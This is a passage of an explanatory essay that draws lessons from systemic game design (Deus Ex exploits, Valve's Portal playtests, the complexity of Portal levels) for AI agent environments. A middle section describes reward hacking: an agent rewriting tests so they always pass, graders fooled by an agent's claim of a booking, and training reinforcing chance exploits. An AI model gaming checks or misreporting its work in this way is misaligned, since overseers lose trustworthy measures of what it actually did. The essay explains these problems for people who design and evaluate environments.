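# What Game Design Practice Teaches About Anticipating Unintended Strategies in AI Agents

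## Why systemic games and AI environments allow solutions nobody planned

A systemic game is a video game whose outcomes come from general rules that apply to all its objects, rather than from events the developers scripted one by one. Water puts out fire, fire burns wood, metal conducts electricity, and the player works out how to use these rules. Designers have built games this way for decades, and players have found solutions the designers never had in mind, some delightful and some ruinous. People who build environments for AI agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, now face a similar problem, because an agent often gets a high score in a way that has little to do with the task.

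The word "systemic" has no official definition, according to the developers' blog for the adventure game Pine (2017). The blog's working definition is setting up rules and systems that lead to scenarios, instead of building the scenarios themselves.

### Two doors

Suppose a locked wooden door stands between the player and a cellar. In a scripted game, the developers write an event that opens the door when the player uses the iron key on it. Holding a lit torch against the wood does nothing, because nobody wrote an event for that. In a systemic game, the door instead has properties, such as being solid, wooden and locked. General rules elsewhere in the code make wood catch fire when a flame touches it and remove burnt objects. The player can still use the key, but can also burn the door down with the torch or by rolling a burning barrel down the stairs.

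Perhaps the designers locked that door so that the player would have to get the key from the innkeeper, who also explains much of the plot. A player who uses the torch to get through never meets her and misses that explanation.

*Scripting Versus Emergence* (Sweetser and Wiles, 2005) draws the same contrast with a gun and a window. In a scripted game, the code for the gun must list everything the gun can affect, so it breaks only the windows on the list. In the rule-based version, the gun fires a bullet with certain properties, such as heat or ballistic damage, and anything made of glass responds to them. Writers of text adventures also arrived at this method. *Emergent Puzzle Solutions* (2008), a blog post, describes code in which attributes or classes, rather than item-specific rules, determine how objects interact. Its author had worked on a library that simulated burning fire, soaking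 liquids, smoke and breakable objects.

Juul (2002), in *The Open and the Closed*, separates games of "progression", in which the player performs a fixed set of actions, from games of "emergence", in which a few simple rules combine into many situations. He finds that most computer games combine the two. As a quick test, he suggests looking for guides to the game online, since progression games have walkthroughs that list every action, while emergence games have strategy guides full of rules of thumb.

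### Counting the pairs

Rules appeal to studios partly because they save work. Suppose a game has fifty types of object, and the designers want any two of them to respond sensibly when they meet. That makes 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 different pairs. A team that scripts by hand has to consider every pair, even one like a bucket and a bookshelf where nothing should happen, and adding a fifty-first type creates fifty more.

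A designer can instead give the objects properties, perhaps eight in all, such as flammable, burning, wet and metallic. Eight properties form 28 pairs, and each property can also meet itself, so at most 36 rules cover all 1,225 pairs of objects. The designer can then add a new type of object by listing its properties, without writing any new rules.

In his 2001 lecture *The Future of Game Design*, Harvey Smith, lead designer of Deus Ex, illustrates this with collectible card games. If each card's text named every card it affected, the designer would have to think about them all, and the card would have no effect on cards released later. Real cards refer to classes of cards, so the designer doesn't have to consider every permutation. Deus Ex ran partly on rules of this kind.

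That convenience also causes problems, because designers stop thinking about each of the 1,225 pairs, while the rules still determine what happens in all of them. Fifty types also make 19,600 different groups of three, and a player can bring the objects together in any order. Nobody can read through everything that follows from the 36 rules, even though the rules themselves take only an afternoon to read.

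### Unintended solutions and exploits

A game's possibility space is everything a player can do under its rules. In Smith's description, designers set the limits and provide the tools, and players explore. Emergent gameplay is play that arises when rules interact, without anyone having scripted it. Smith's example comes from ChronX, an online strategy game. One power turns a human soldier into a stronger, mechanised unit, and players normally use it on their own side. Another power steals enemy machines. Although the two powers have no explicit connection, a player can use the first to strengthen an enemy soldier, which looks like a blunder, and then use the second to steal the resulting machine.

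An unintended solution is a way of reaching a goal that the designers did not plan. An exploit is an unintended solution that defeats the purpose of the task or breaks the game. Burning the cellar door is an unintended solution, and in a game about improvising it is probably welcome. It is an exploit if the innkeeper's conversation triggers the rest of the story, because a player who skipped the conversation can never finish.

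Juul objects to defining emergence by what the designers failed to predict. A critic using that definition would have to find out what the designers had expected, and would have to count every trick that surprised them as emergent, even though some of these tricks follow from the rules in one easy step. Juul is right about emergence, which is a property of the rules. But whether a strategy is unintended also depends on what someone planned, so a designer deciding whether to patch the game has to consider the plan as well.

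### Why testing misses things

Designers can look for unplanned solutions before release by running playtests, sessions in which they watch someone play to learn how the design works in practice. Playtests reveal a great deal, but Sweetser and Wiles warn that emergent events can be too numerous or too subtle for a team to predict or to detect in testing.

Suppose one session in 1,000 reveals a certain trick. A single session then misses it with probability 0.999, and 100 sessions all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.905. A studio that runs 100 playtests has a 90% chance of releasing the game without ever having seen the trick. If a million people then play one session each, about a thousand of them will stumble on it. Compare a commoner fault, say a menu that confuses one player in three:

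| Sessions | Chance that all miss a fault seen in 1 session of 3 | Chance that all miss a trick seen in 1 session of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 99.5% |
| 100 | practically nil | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically nil | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically nil | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | practically nil | practically nil |

Small tests therefore work well for finding the faults in the middle column. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found in 11 studies that a simple random process described well how discoveries accumulate as a team tests more users. They used early results to estimate how many problems remained. Such estimates are less reliable for rare tricks, because the easy problems turn up first and keep recurring, while the rest take more and more sessions to find.

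No studio can run enough tests to reach the bottom row of the table. Players put more than 10 million hours into the role-playing game Baldur's Gate 3 over its launch weekend, according to GameSpot's *Baldur's Gate 3 Launch Weekend Stats Revealed, Over 10 Million Hours Played*. A hundred testers working 2,000 hours a year would need fifty years to play that much.

Developers of language models have the same gap between test and release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluations at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployment at billions a day. Because some queries are more likely than others to draw out a harmful answer, the researchers give each query its own probability *p* of doing so. The chance of at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which is the playtest formula with the probabilities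 allowed to vary. They also found that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries rises, so a developer can forecast failures that have not happened yet. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a dangerous failure.

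All these calculations assume that sessions are independent, but players' sessions often are not. Ten employees who have played the same build all year share the same habits, so 100 of their sessions reveal less than 100 sessions by strangers would. After release, one player can post a video of a trick and thousands of others will use it that evening, which is more than the calculations would predict. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and their misuse forecasts cover only adversaries who do not adapt.

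### Agents that search for reward

Training breaks the assumption of independence by design. An environment is the simulated or software world in which an AI agent acts, together with its tasks and scoring. The agent attempts a task, and a grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. In reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, that score serves as the reward, and behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely in later attempts. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI. They list typical environments such as a software project with a bug to fix, a copy of a holiday-rental website and an imitation spreadsheet program.

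AI environments can be as systemic as any game. A coding agent can read files, change them and run programs, and these few general powers apply to almost everything on the machine, which may include the files that the grader uses. Suppose the designers want the agent to repair a bug, and the grader runs a set of tests and gives full reward if they pass. An agent that rewrites the tests so that they always pass earns the same reward as one that repairs the bug. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward or score without doing what the designers wanted. Graders can also check the wrong thing. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's closing message that it has booked a flight from the existence of a reservation in the database. A grader that checks only the message will give the reward even if no reservation exists.

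The US standards agency NIST judges such cases by the evaluator's intent. A solution can count as a problem even if the model broke no explicit instruction and did not understand that it was cheating. Juul's complaint about reading designers' minds is weaker here, because the evaluators know what they meant to measure, and a score that comes from a loophole does not measure it. Such a score also disadvantages models that keep to the spirit of the task.

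The trick that turns up once in 1,000 attempts has about a 12% chance of appearing in a batch of 128 attempts at the same task. A tester who ran 128 sessions without seeing it would still have a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it on the 129th. In training, reinforcing one success makes the trick more likely in later attempts. If each round of reinforcement doubled the odds of the trick (an invented rate, and real ones vary), ten rounds would take it from one attempt in 1,000 to about one in two.

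Hard tasks make this worse. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. But an exploit found by chance also counts as a success if it passes the grader's checks. If it is the only attempt that passes, training reinforces only the exploit.

Human players also search for good strategies, as Juul observes, and a game whose best strategy is dull is a dull game. But a bored player stops playing, and an agent's reward usually has no term for boredom. RL may also build general search habits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that such training can teach models to persist, look for creative solutions and try unlikely ones when nothing better is available. These habits help with honest work, but they are also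 well suited to finding exploits, which the games company EA has trained agents to do. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit environments reduce reward hacking, but no solution that holds up as capabilities grow quickly.

### Testing, triage and boundaries

Testing, the search for unplanned solutions, is one of three practices that game studios and AI developers use to manage them. It includes playtests, telemetry and red-teaming. Telemetry automatically records data about players or agents, such as positions, deaths, purchases or tool calls. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

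Triage means deciding whether to keep, change or remove an unintended solution, and how urgently. Removal is not always the right choice. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The evaluation counted the attempt as a failure, although the customer was better off. Someone has to decide whether the policy, the grader or the model needs to change.

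A boundary is a limit on where a player or agent can go or what it can affect. Sweetser and Wiles recommend setting a game's boundaries, such as its story and objectives, by hand and letting interactions emerge within them. In AI work the boundary is often called a "sandbox", a word that game designers and software engineers use differently. To a game designer, a sandbox is an open play area where players experiment and set their own goals. To a software engineer, it is an isolated computer, real or simulated, that keeps a program's actions from affecting other systems. An AI environment can be both, so if the isolation fails, the agent's experiments can affect real systems outside it.

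## Deus Ex: general rules and the strategies they let through

Deus Ex, a 2000 game from the studio Ion Storm Austin, mixes a first-person shooter with a role-playing game. Its designers wanted players to find their own ways through each level, and players found some that the designers would have blocked if they had thought of them. Harvey Smith's 2001 lecture describes several of these strategies, along with places where the designers kept too much control.

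The game was only partly systemic. Smith mentions an important room with exactly three entrances, each planned for a different approach. Other parts ran on general rules. For example, a player could muffle the sound of movement at any time, and how much this helped depended on factors such as the enemy's type and distance. Looking back, Smith found that the game's successes tended to come from the general rules and its failures from special cases and scripts.

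### From bullet to glass

The gun and window that Sweetser and Wiles describe come from Smith's lecture, where they illustrate a layer between objects. When the bullet hits the glass, the game takes each property that the bullet carries, looks up what that property does to glass and applies the result. The table of rules might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Property | Glass | Locked container | Guard |
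|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic damage | Shatters | Weakens, then opens | Loses health |
| Heat | No effect | Burns if wooden | Loses health |
| Electricity | No effect | No effect | Falls unconscious |

A game may have thousands of types of object, and a team that links them by hand will forget some. In Smith's example, a bullet bounces off a potted plant because nobody linked the two, and the player remembers that the room is fake. If the team instead tags the plant as breakable, it responds to every weapon in the game.

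Developers can add such a layer in stages, as Smith shows with a flock of birds. In the crudest version, the birds fly up when the player comes within a set distance. In a better one, each weapon also sends a message that makes birds scatter. In the third, the birds respond to any loud noise, bright flash or rapid movement. Only the third version would let a player scare the birds by knocking over a crate if nobody on the team had planned for that.

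Smith also describes a longer chain from System Shock 2, an earlier game by other studios. A player who had run out of ammunition was under attack from a mutant and an automatic gun turret. The player used telekinesis to pull an explosive barrel through the turret's line of fire. The turret shot the barrel, and the explosion destroyed the turret and killed the mutant. The developers had made telekinesis work on objects tagged as movable and turret fire work on objects tagged as explosive. The barrel had both tags, so the player's strategy worked even though nobody had written a rule for it.

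### The exploding soldier and the climbing mines

One type of enemy soldier in Deus Ex explodes when it dies. The designers expected players to learn this and stop using close-range weapons on it. They used a generic explosion, which damages anything that can take damage. In a more traditional game, they would have linked the explosion directly to the player, who would lose health if standing too near.

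The studio's own testers were the first to lead the soldier to a locked container before killing it, so that the blast would open the container. Fans later found the same trick and used it on doors and safes, which saved their lock-picking supplies. The designers had never thought of it, and Smith says they were delighted.

Players also found a new use for the proximity mine, an explosive that sticks to walls. The mine was a solid object, so players could stand on it once it was attached. A player could attach one mine, hop onto it, attach a second a bit higher and hop onto that, then retrieve the first, place it higher still and repeat the process. This worked on any wall in the game and let players climb out of the area the designers had planned for them.

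The player needs only two mines to climb a wall of any height, because they can retrieve and reuse each one. If they couldn't, a wall twenty steps high would have used up twenty mines, and the player's supply would have limited which walls they could climb.

Smith's team did not catch this before release. A trick can be hard to think of even when it follows easily from the rules and looks obvious in hindsight. Juul classes this one as mere "rule interaction", like rocket-jumping in the shooter Quake III, where players fire a rocket at the ground and fly up on the blast. But Juul (2008), in the lecture slides *Emergence, cybernetic systems*, also points out that proximity mines "don't afford climbing", meaning that nothing about a mine's appearance suggests that it is a step. A designer who checks that each object does what its appearance suggests will test whether the mine explodes, and may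 never try standing on it.

### Why one trick was welcome

Smith presents the mines as an undesirable case and the soldier as a desirable one, although both surprised the designers and both let a player past an obstacle without the usual tools. He never states his standard in a single sentence, but he comes closest when he says that developers must guard against "anything that outright breaks the game". The two tricks do differ in how much they break the game.

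The designers put the locked container there for players to open. A player who uses the soldier to open it spends slightly fewer resources than planned, but has to find the right kind of soldier nearby, lead it to the container and stay clear of the blast. The rest of the level still works. Mine climbing, by contrast, works everywhere and uses up no resources. Level designers use walls to control where players go and what they meet first, so a player who can climb any wall can skip whatever the designers put along the way. Juul says the trick broke the structure of many levels.

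On this reading, a trick is less welcome the more it lets players ignore what is in the level instead of giving them another way to deal with it. Smith calls the mine example undesirable, but immediately adds that the team was delighted by the system's flexibility and the players' ingenuity. Sweetser and Wiles use the mine ladders to illustrate the freedom that emergent games give players.

How much harm an escape does also depends on what is outside the boundary. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, the game's director says that the team expected players to get into places where they shouldn't be, and put things like crates outside the map boundaries so that players could get back. The crates would help players however they had got out, so the designers did not need to know about the mines. Spector adds that the team papered over some other exploits before release,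 that the game proved sturdier than they had any right to expect, and that luck played a big role.

### The alarm that nobody could avoid

At one point in Deus Ex, the plot required the player to set off an alarm in a research laboratory. The designers made this alarm a special case, so no skill or equipment could prevent it. Some players had spent most of their time and resources becoming experts at defeating security systems, but they still set it off. Smith said players felt "completely robbed".

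Smith calls this a forced failure, meaning that the game gives the player a task that the player cannot complete, such as saving a princess who dies whatever happens. The definition comes from a glossary he attached to a 2003 talk, which the forum user LESS T_T later copied out. The glossary's entry on "intentionality" helps explain the anger. Smith uses the word for a player's ability to set goals and make plans based on an understanding of how the game works, and he says random or unpredictable behaviour undermines it. The security experts had made a plan hours earlier based on the rule that skill defeats alarms, and the designers suspended that rule just when the plan should have worked. Players who would have set off the alarm anyway had much less reason to feel cheated.

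Smaller inconsistencies did similar harm. Many levels offered three routes, suited to stealth, combat or hacking, and players who preferred to look for underwater passages soon noticed the limits. They began guessing what the designer wanted instead of working out what the rules allowed.

Even a general rule can feel inconsistent if players cannot see it. In Deus Ex, noise spread in a sphere and alerted guards within range, even through walls. The game calculated what the player heard separately, and could muffle a sound coming through a door. Many players therefore closed doors before making noise, and felt let down when guards heard them anyway. For the sequel, the team planned to use one sound model for both players and guards. Sounds would bounce off surfaces a limited number of times, and carpet would muffle them.

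The game designer Tom Francis's first rule for emergence is that a game must run mainly on consistent rules that are clear to the player. In his example from Deus Ex, players can move crates, crates block vision, and turrets attack only what they can see, so a turret will not shoot a player who is behind a big enough crate.

### Closing an exploit without breaking the rules

The quickest way to close an exploit is to forbid that one thing, but each special-case ban makes the rules less reliable. Smith says that if the team had known about the mines, it might have capped the height at which players could place them. That would have kept players inside the levels, but a mine would then have stuck to a wall at one height and not at another, for no reason a player could work out. This is the same kind of exception as the alarm, though much milder, since most players would never run into it.

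Special cases can also combine with the general rules to produce new tricks. In PC Gamer's *The designers of Dishonored, Bioshock 2 and Deus Ex swap stories*, one panelist recalls hacking a computer terminal in Deus Ex when a guard ran in. Guards can't shoot a player who is using a computer, so this one stood there with his gun pointed at the player's head. The player would have died instantly if he had left the terminal. Instead, he used it to open a nearby cell door, which nudged the guard round a corner and left the player free to attack him.

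A designer can sometimes fix the problem with another general rule. If mines fell off the wall under a person's weight, nobody could climb them, and players could learn this in one try and rely on it afterwards. But the rule would apply throughout the game, so the designer might have to retest every level in which players stand on something fixed to a wall, and some harmless shortcuts would disappear.

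Developers can also remove one of the objects involved. PC Gamer's *When bugs become features* describes WizMUD, an online chatroom with simple graphics, where players discovered that shrink potions could make items enormous. When one of these items hit a set of windchimes, the server crashed. The developers removed the windchimes and left the potions working as before. Removing a weapon that players use throughout a game would be a harder decision.

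### What bulletproofing costs

Smith calls this defensive work "bulletproofing" and says that it takes time and effort, but gives no figures. He thinks the freedom that players felt in Deus Ex "more than made up for" the exploits and the extra feedback players needed. He also expects simulation to save money overall. Sweetser and Wiles agree that building a game can become more efficient, but say emergent games often need considerable early planning, a lot of tuning and extensive testing. Developers therefore spend some of the saving on finding out what the rules allow.

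Designers also have to work on the tricks they want to keep. By the time of the PC Gamer panel, Smith was at Arkane Studios, where he had directed the Dishonored games. He described watching testers chain powers together in unexpected ways that "often" needed "a little support" from the developers, such as new animations. Players now expect higher production standards, so it is no longer enough for a strange combination to function.

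Spector had come to value such moments while working on the role-playing game Ultima VI. One puzzle had a gate with its lever on the far side, and the planned solution was a telekinesis spell. Spector watched a tester who did not have the spell and was sure the tester was stuck. But the tester's party included a mouse called Sherry, who slipped under the gate and pulled the lever. Spector decided that designers should plan for solutions like this, instead of having them happen as bugs.

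Testing did not find every strategy that Deus Ex allowed. A year after release, Spector watched a tester from the publisher quietly move explosive barrels around a guarded doorway, wait for the right moment and fire one shot from the weakest gun in the game. The shot took out the guard at the door, the laser triggers across it and two guards on the other side. Spector was certain that nobody had tried this before.

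### Deciding what the game is for

Harvey Smith returned to the subject with another designer, Randy Smith, at the 2004 Game Developers Conference. According to the conference abstract, reprinted in Grand Text Auto's *Find a Way to San Jose* (2003), their talk would cover "practical recipes" and the costs, benefits and risks of emergence. The talk, *Practical Techniques for Implementing Emergent Gameplay* (2004), uses the MDA framework, which separates a game's mechanics (its rules) from its dynamics (what happens when people play) and its aesthetics (the feelings the designers want players to have).

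The talk first covers how to create emergence, then how to judge it. Designers create it by adding indirect connections between mechanics, and related mechanics are a good place to focus their effort. They then ask what their aesthetic goals are, whether the emergence is meaningful, how involved the player is, and how the player perceives it. Under this approach, two studios with different goals could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same trick.

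Something similar happened with Wildfire, a two-dimensional stealth game in which the player controls fire, water and earth. A player can turn water into ice and throw it at a guard, who freezes inside a solid block that the player can stand on. The designer, Dan Hindes, had assumed that players would freeze living guards, but the rule also applied to dead ones. Players could also carry bodies to hide them from other guards. One player froze a dead guard, threw a second body on top and froze that too, making a staircase of ice to places that Hindes had not meant players to reach.

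Building stairs out of frozen guards is nearly the same strategy as the mine climb, with bodies in place of mines. Hindes kept it and decided to reinforce ice staircases as something players could do. He had made Wildfire to explore systemic design on a small scale, so the strategy fit the game's purpose. He told PC Gamer that including such strategies adds "exponentially" more development time. The staircase also takes more to build than the mine ladder, since every step needs another body.

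The developers of Deep Sixed, a game about keeping a ramshackle spaceship going, were more worried when players began recording the mating calls of prey animals and playing them to distract predators. They feared this would make survival too easy. In practice, some predators ignored the call, and those that came often joined others in their pack to finish off the prey. The trick might gain a player a few critical seconds, so the developers left it in.

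## Portal: weekly playtests and a rule for which shortcuts to keep

Portal is a first-person puzzle game that Valve released in 2007. The player carries a gun that opens two linked portals on certain surfaces, and whatever enters one portal leaves the other at the same speed. The player crosses a series of test chambers, numbered 00 to 19, and then escapes from the laboratory. Because the gun joins distant surfaces, it also gives players many shortcuts through the puzzles. Valve's developers found these shortcuts by watching people play, and then had to decide which to remove.

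### Testing from the first week

Most of the team had made a portal game, Narbacular Drop, as students, and had tested it only in the last month of development. In *Thinking With Portals* (2008), project lead Kim Swift writes that those tests revealed several problems and bugs far too late to fix most of them.

The team at Valve had a rough first room running within a week and started testing it almost at once, although players only had to wait for a portal to appear and walk through it. The player woke up in a cage edged with shimmering beams. Swift and Wolpaw recall in *Integrating Narrative and Design*, a 2008 talk, that the first testers could not tell why the beams stopped them, so the team replaced the beams with glass.

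From then on, about once a week and whenever there was a significant new piece to try, the team brought in someone who had never played the game. The developers asked this person to play as if at home, watched the whole session, and then changed the levels. For example, several testers got stuck on a puzzle that required redirecting a ball of energy twice. The team put two easier rooms before it, each with a single redirection, and later testers understood the idea much faster.

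Valve already had rules for playtests, described in *Valve's Design Process for Creating Half-Life 2* (Speyrer and Jacobson, 2006). The level's designers attend but give no hints and answer no questions, and the testers come from outside the company. Each cycle of testing and changes lasts one or two weeks, since a shorter one leaves too little time to change anything.

Mike Ambinder, an experimental psychologist at Valve, described the reasoning in slides from 2009. He treats a design as a hypothesis about what players will enjoy and uses playtests as experiments to check it. He recommends watching players because what they do matters more than what they say, though he also sees a use for statistics. Observation can still be biased, since players may behave differently when someone is watching, one striking event can colour the designer's view of a whole session, and somebody has to interpret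 what the player did.

These playtests are meant to find out whether the game is fun, and Ambinder also warns that they are "not bug testing". A newcomer who plays as if at home is trying to reach the exit and may find a shortcut on the way, but hasn't been asked to look for one.

If Valve had tested Portal with one newcomer a week for its 26 months of development, it would have run about 113 sessions and probably still missed a trick seen in one session in 1,000. That count also overstates how much testing the final version of a room would get, because each session tests only that week's version. If Valve had changed a chamber and ten newcomers had then played it before release, there would have been a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten missed a trick that one player in ten would find.

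### What Valve did about the shortcuts

Players who finish Portal can listen to recorded comments by its developers, which Portal Wiki's *Portal developer commentary* transcribes. Some comments describe shortcuts that testers found.

Chamber 04 teaches players that a box can hold down a button, which keeps a door open. Testers often stood on the button themselves, shot a portal through the open doorway and ignored the box. Chet Faliszek, one of the developers, calls this solution clever but "a failure", because the room was meant to teach the connection between boxes and buttons. Valve added a glass barrier to prevent it.

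In chamber 07, moving platforms ran along electrified rails, and testers hopped along the rails to the exit. Valve made the rails deadly, but in harder puzzles later in the game, even skilled testers got frustrated when one touch killed them. The deadly rails were an example of the overcorrection that Speyrer and Jacobson warn designers against. The team then replaced the rails with beams of light, which players can't walk on or be killed by. Players don't expect to be able to stand on light, so the beams gave them no exception to learn, unlike the height limit that Harvey Smith considered for the mines in Deus Ex.

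In Chamber 13, players could send a box through a portal to the far side of a door and end up shut in a room with buttons but no box. According to Portal Wiki, this could happen in almost any puzzle with boxes and doors. Valve wrote triggers to detect these cases and added tubes that deliver replacement boxes. Like the crates outside the map in Deus Ex, the tubes let players recover from a mistake the designers had not prevented.

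In chamber 14, a few testers placed a portal on the floor and used the pit of a rising staircase to skip the rest of the puzzle. Jeep Barnett, another developer, says Valve usually reworked a level if players could bypass large parts of it too easily. But here, and in a few other cases, the shortcut arguably took more skill than solving the puzzle properly, so Valve "let the ninja solution stand".

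### The rule these decisions imply

The developers never state a general rule, but their decisions suggest that they close a shortcut if it lets players miss something they need to learn or if it is easier than the puzzle it skips. Other shortcuts can stay. The table applies this rule to the four cases above and two more from the same commentary.

| Chamber and strategy | Does the player miss a lesson? | Is it harder than the intended way? | Valve's decision |
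|---|---|---|---|
| 04: portal through the doorway | Yes | Unclear | Closed |
| 07: hopping along the rails | Probably | Apparently not | Closed |
| 13: box on the wrong side of a door | No, but the player is stuck | Does not apply | Supplied a new box |
| 14: portal in the stair pit | Apparently not | Arguably yes | Kept |
| 15: running between two rooms | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| 16: charging at the turrets | No | No | Kept |

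The stairs in chamber 15 show that skill is the less important half of the rule. Valve wanted players to realise that portals make long distances short. Many testers instead ran up and down the stairs between two rooms and never thought of using portals, which would have been easier. A rule based on skill alone would have allowed the running. Valve replaced the stairs with very slow lifts, which made running useless for everyone.

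The turrets in chamber 16 fit the rule less well. Players can defeat these talking guns with clever use of portals, but they can also simply charge at them. Valve accepted this, possibly because a player who charges a turret still has to deal with it, while a player who hops along the rails misses the puzzle altogether. The same distinction separated the exploding soldier from the climbing mines in Deus Ex. Chamber 13 falls outside the rule because the player gains nothing by getting stuck, so the designer has to ask instead whether the player can still finish.

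Valve sometimes changed its plans because of what testers did. Some catwalks late in the game were originally only decoration, but testers kept trying to reach them, so Valve redesigned the area to require players to walk on them.

Perhaps Valve closed the common shortcuts and left the rare ones, a simpler rule that would explain much of this equally well. Testers "often" bypassed the box in chamber 04, and "many" ran up the stairs in chamber 15, while only "a few" found the trick in chamber 14. Barnett gives skill as the reason for Valve's choices, but hard tricks also tend to be rare, so these cases cannot fully separate the two explanations.

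Once one player posts a video of a trick, others need only enough skill to copy it, which may be much less than it took to discover. Reinforcement learning can likewise train an agent to repeat a trick it first found by luck. A designer who keeps a shortcut because it is difficult therefore needs to know how difficult it is to repeat once someone has found it.

### Does testing remove the puzzle?

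Jonathan Blow, who designed the puzzle games Braid and The Witness, objected to this way of working when he criticized Portal 2 to Edge magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer. When a studio watches how people react to a puzzle game and refines it to suit them, he said, "you start to get rid of the puzzles". He also felt that the designers were "fighting the portals all the time". He would have liked a game in which players could place a portal on any surface and get from anywhere to anywhere else, even if that made it harder to learn.

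In another part of the interview, which the blog Reality Is a Game reproduces, Blow explains why he thinks this happens. In a linear game, a player who cannot solve one puzzle cannot play the rest of the game, so designers make sure that nobody gets stuck, and the results are "fake puzzles". In the version of The Witness he was making at the time, players could reach the ending after any five of seven challenges, so he could leave some puzzles very hard.

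Valve's own comments support his view. In chamber 17 of the first game, testers kept leaving behind a box that they were supposed to use as a shield, so Valve had the game's AI character talk about the box "a lot". Portal Wiki's *Portal 2 developer commentary* describes a scene near the end of the sequel in which testers often fired the wrong one of their two portals and died. The game now detects this mistake and moves the player's other portal to the right place, so a player who fires the wrong one survives without having solved anything.

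But the same commentary contains the best reply to Blow. One two-player puzzle depended on a mid-air collision, and early testers took so long over it that they were "nearly ripping out their hair". Yet almost all of them called it their favourite moment in the two-player game. Valve added a puzzle just before it in which two cubes repeatedly collided. Testers then solved the main puzzle much faster, which would have counted as a success on solution times alone, but the puzzle lost nearly all its appeal. The team therefore taught part of the idea four chambers earlier, added subtler hints and left players to make the last step themselves.

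Valve also tried asking players to solve chambers with as few portals as possible. It could not make this work in the main story, so it put the idea into optional challenge maps. This is close to Blow's own solution, since players can finish the story without playing those maps. In PC Gamer's *Valve on their insane Portal 2 ideas*, project lead Josh Weier says Valve tested the whole of Portal 2 every week with newcomers, experts and "everyone in between".

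Blow playtests too, but he told NYU Game Center that he almost never does it for feedback. He treats it as a "reality check" on whether the game is what he thinks it is. He also says Valve's aim of giving players the best possible experience is legitimate. So the dispute is mainly about what a designer should do after watching a player fail. If every failure leads to a change, the puzzles will get easier, but the mid-air collision shows that Valve did not always work that way.

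### Can a computer check every route?

Playtests only sample what players might do. A program that tried every possible route through a level would find every shortcut, including those no tester took. *The Computational Complexity of Portal and Other 3D Video Games* (Demaine, Lockhart and Lynch, 2018) studies whether a player can get from the start of a given level to the exit at all, a simpler question that such a program would have to answer. It considers generalised levels, which can be any size and contain any number of objects.

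Their answers use two standard measures of difficulty. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder problems. A PSPACE-complete problem is in PSPACE and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

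Deciding whether a Portal level can be finished is NP-hard, even if the level contains only turrets and long drops. The proof turns a logic problem into a level. For each statement in the problem, the player jumps down one of two drops, labelled true and false, and cannot climb back up. Each path lets the player disable certain turrets from behind. Later the player must pass a series of barriers. Each barrier has three corridors guarded by turrets, and the player needs at least one of them to be safe. The player can reach the exit only if some set of true and false choices satisfies the logic problem.

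The problem is PSPACE-complete with boxes, weighted buttons and doors, the same objects as in chamber 04. The proof does not need the portal gun. Its basic unit is a room with one box and two buttons. Each button opens different doors elsewhere, so the position of the box works like a switch. The room's one door stays open only while something is pressing a button, so the player can't carry the box away. After changing a switch, the player has to walk through corridors that are passable only if the neighbouring switches are in a permitted combination. Finding a way to the exit then amounts to solving a puzzle about reversing arrows in a network, which earlier researchers had proved PSPACE-complete.

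Fifty such switches have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion every second would need 13 days to check them all. For a hundred switches, it would need about 40 trillion years. A clever program could skip many combinations, but the proof makes it very unlikely that any program can skip enough in every level.

Checking whether a level has a shortcut is at least as hard as checking whether it has a solution. Suppose a designer puts a box in a sealed room and says the lesson is to touch it. No player can reach the box, so every route to the exit is a shortcut. A program that could tell whether a shortcut exists could therefore also tell whether the level has a solution.

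These results concern methods that must work for every level, however large, so they do not show that any particular small room is hard to check. Demaine and colleagues describe an exhaustive search for levels with portals, long drops and grids that erase portals. It lists every combination of the player's position, speed and direction of view with the positions of the two portals, then looks for a path to the exit. The search is practical when the numbers describing the level are small, as in levels built from blocks.

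An exhaustive search of a Portal level would also finish eventually, because the number of objects stays limited. A machine that supplies boxes makes a new one only after the old one is destroyed. In some other games, an exhaustive search might never finish. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for several Mario games, no program can correctly determine whether every level can be finished if any number of enemies can gather in one place.

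Researchers have used exhaustive checks on smaller puzzle games. Refraction teaches fractions by having players bend, split and combine laser beams. One level was meant to make players add 1/12 and 1/12 to get 2/12. The designers included two beams of 1/6 as a trap for players who would add the denominators too and get 2/12. They noticed only much later that a player could send one of those beams straight to the target without adding anything, because 1/6 equals 2/12.

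Smith, Butler and Popović, in *Quantifying over Play* (2013), built a program that makes Refraction puzzles without such shortcuts. It requires that every arrangement *t* that solves a puzzle *p* also uses the concept the designer wants to teach:

Solves(*t*, *p*) ⇒ Concept(*t*, *p*)

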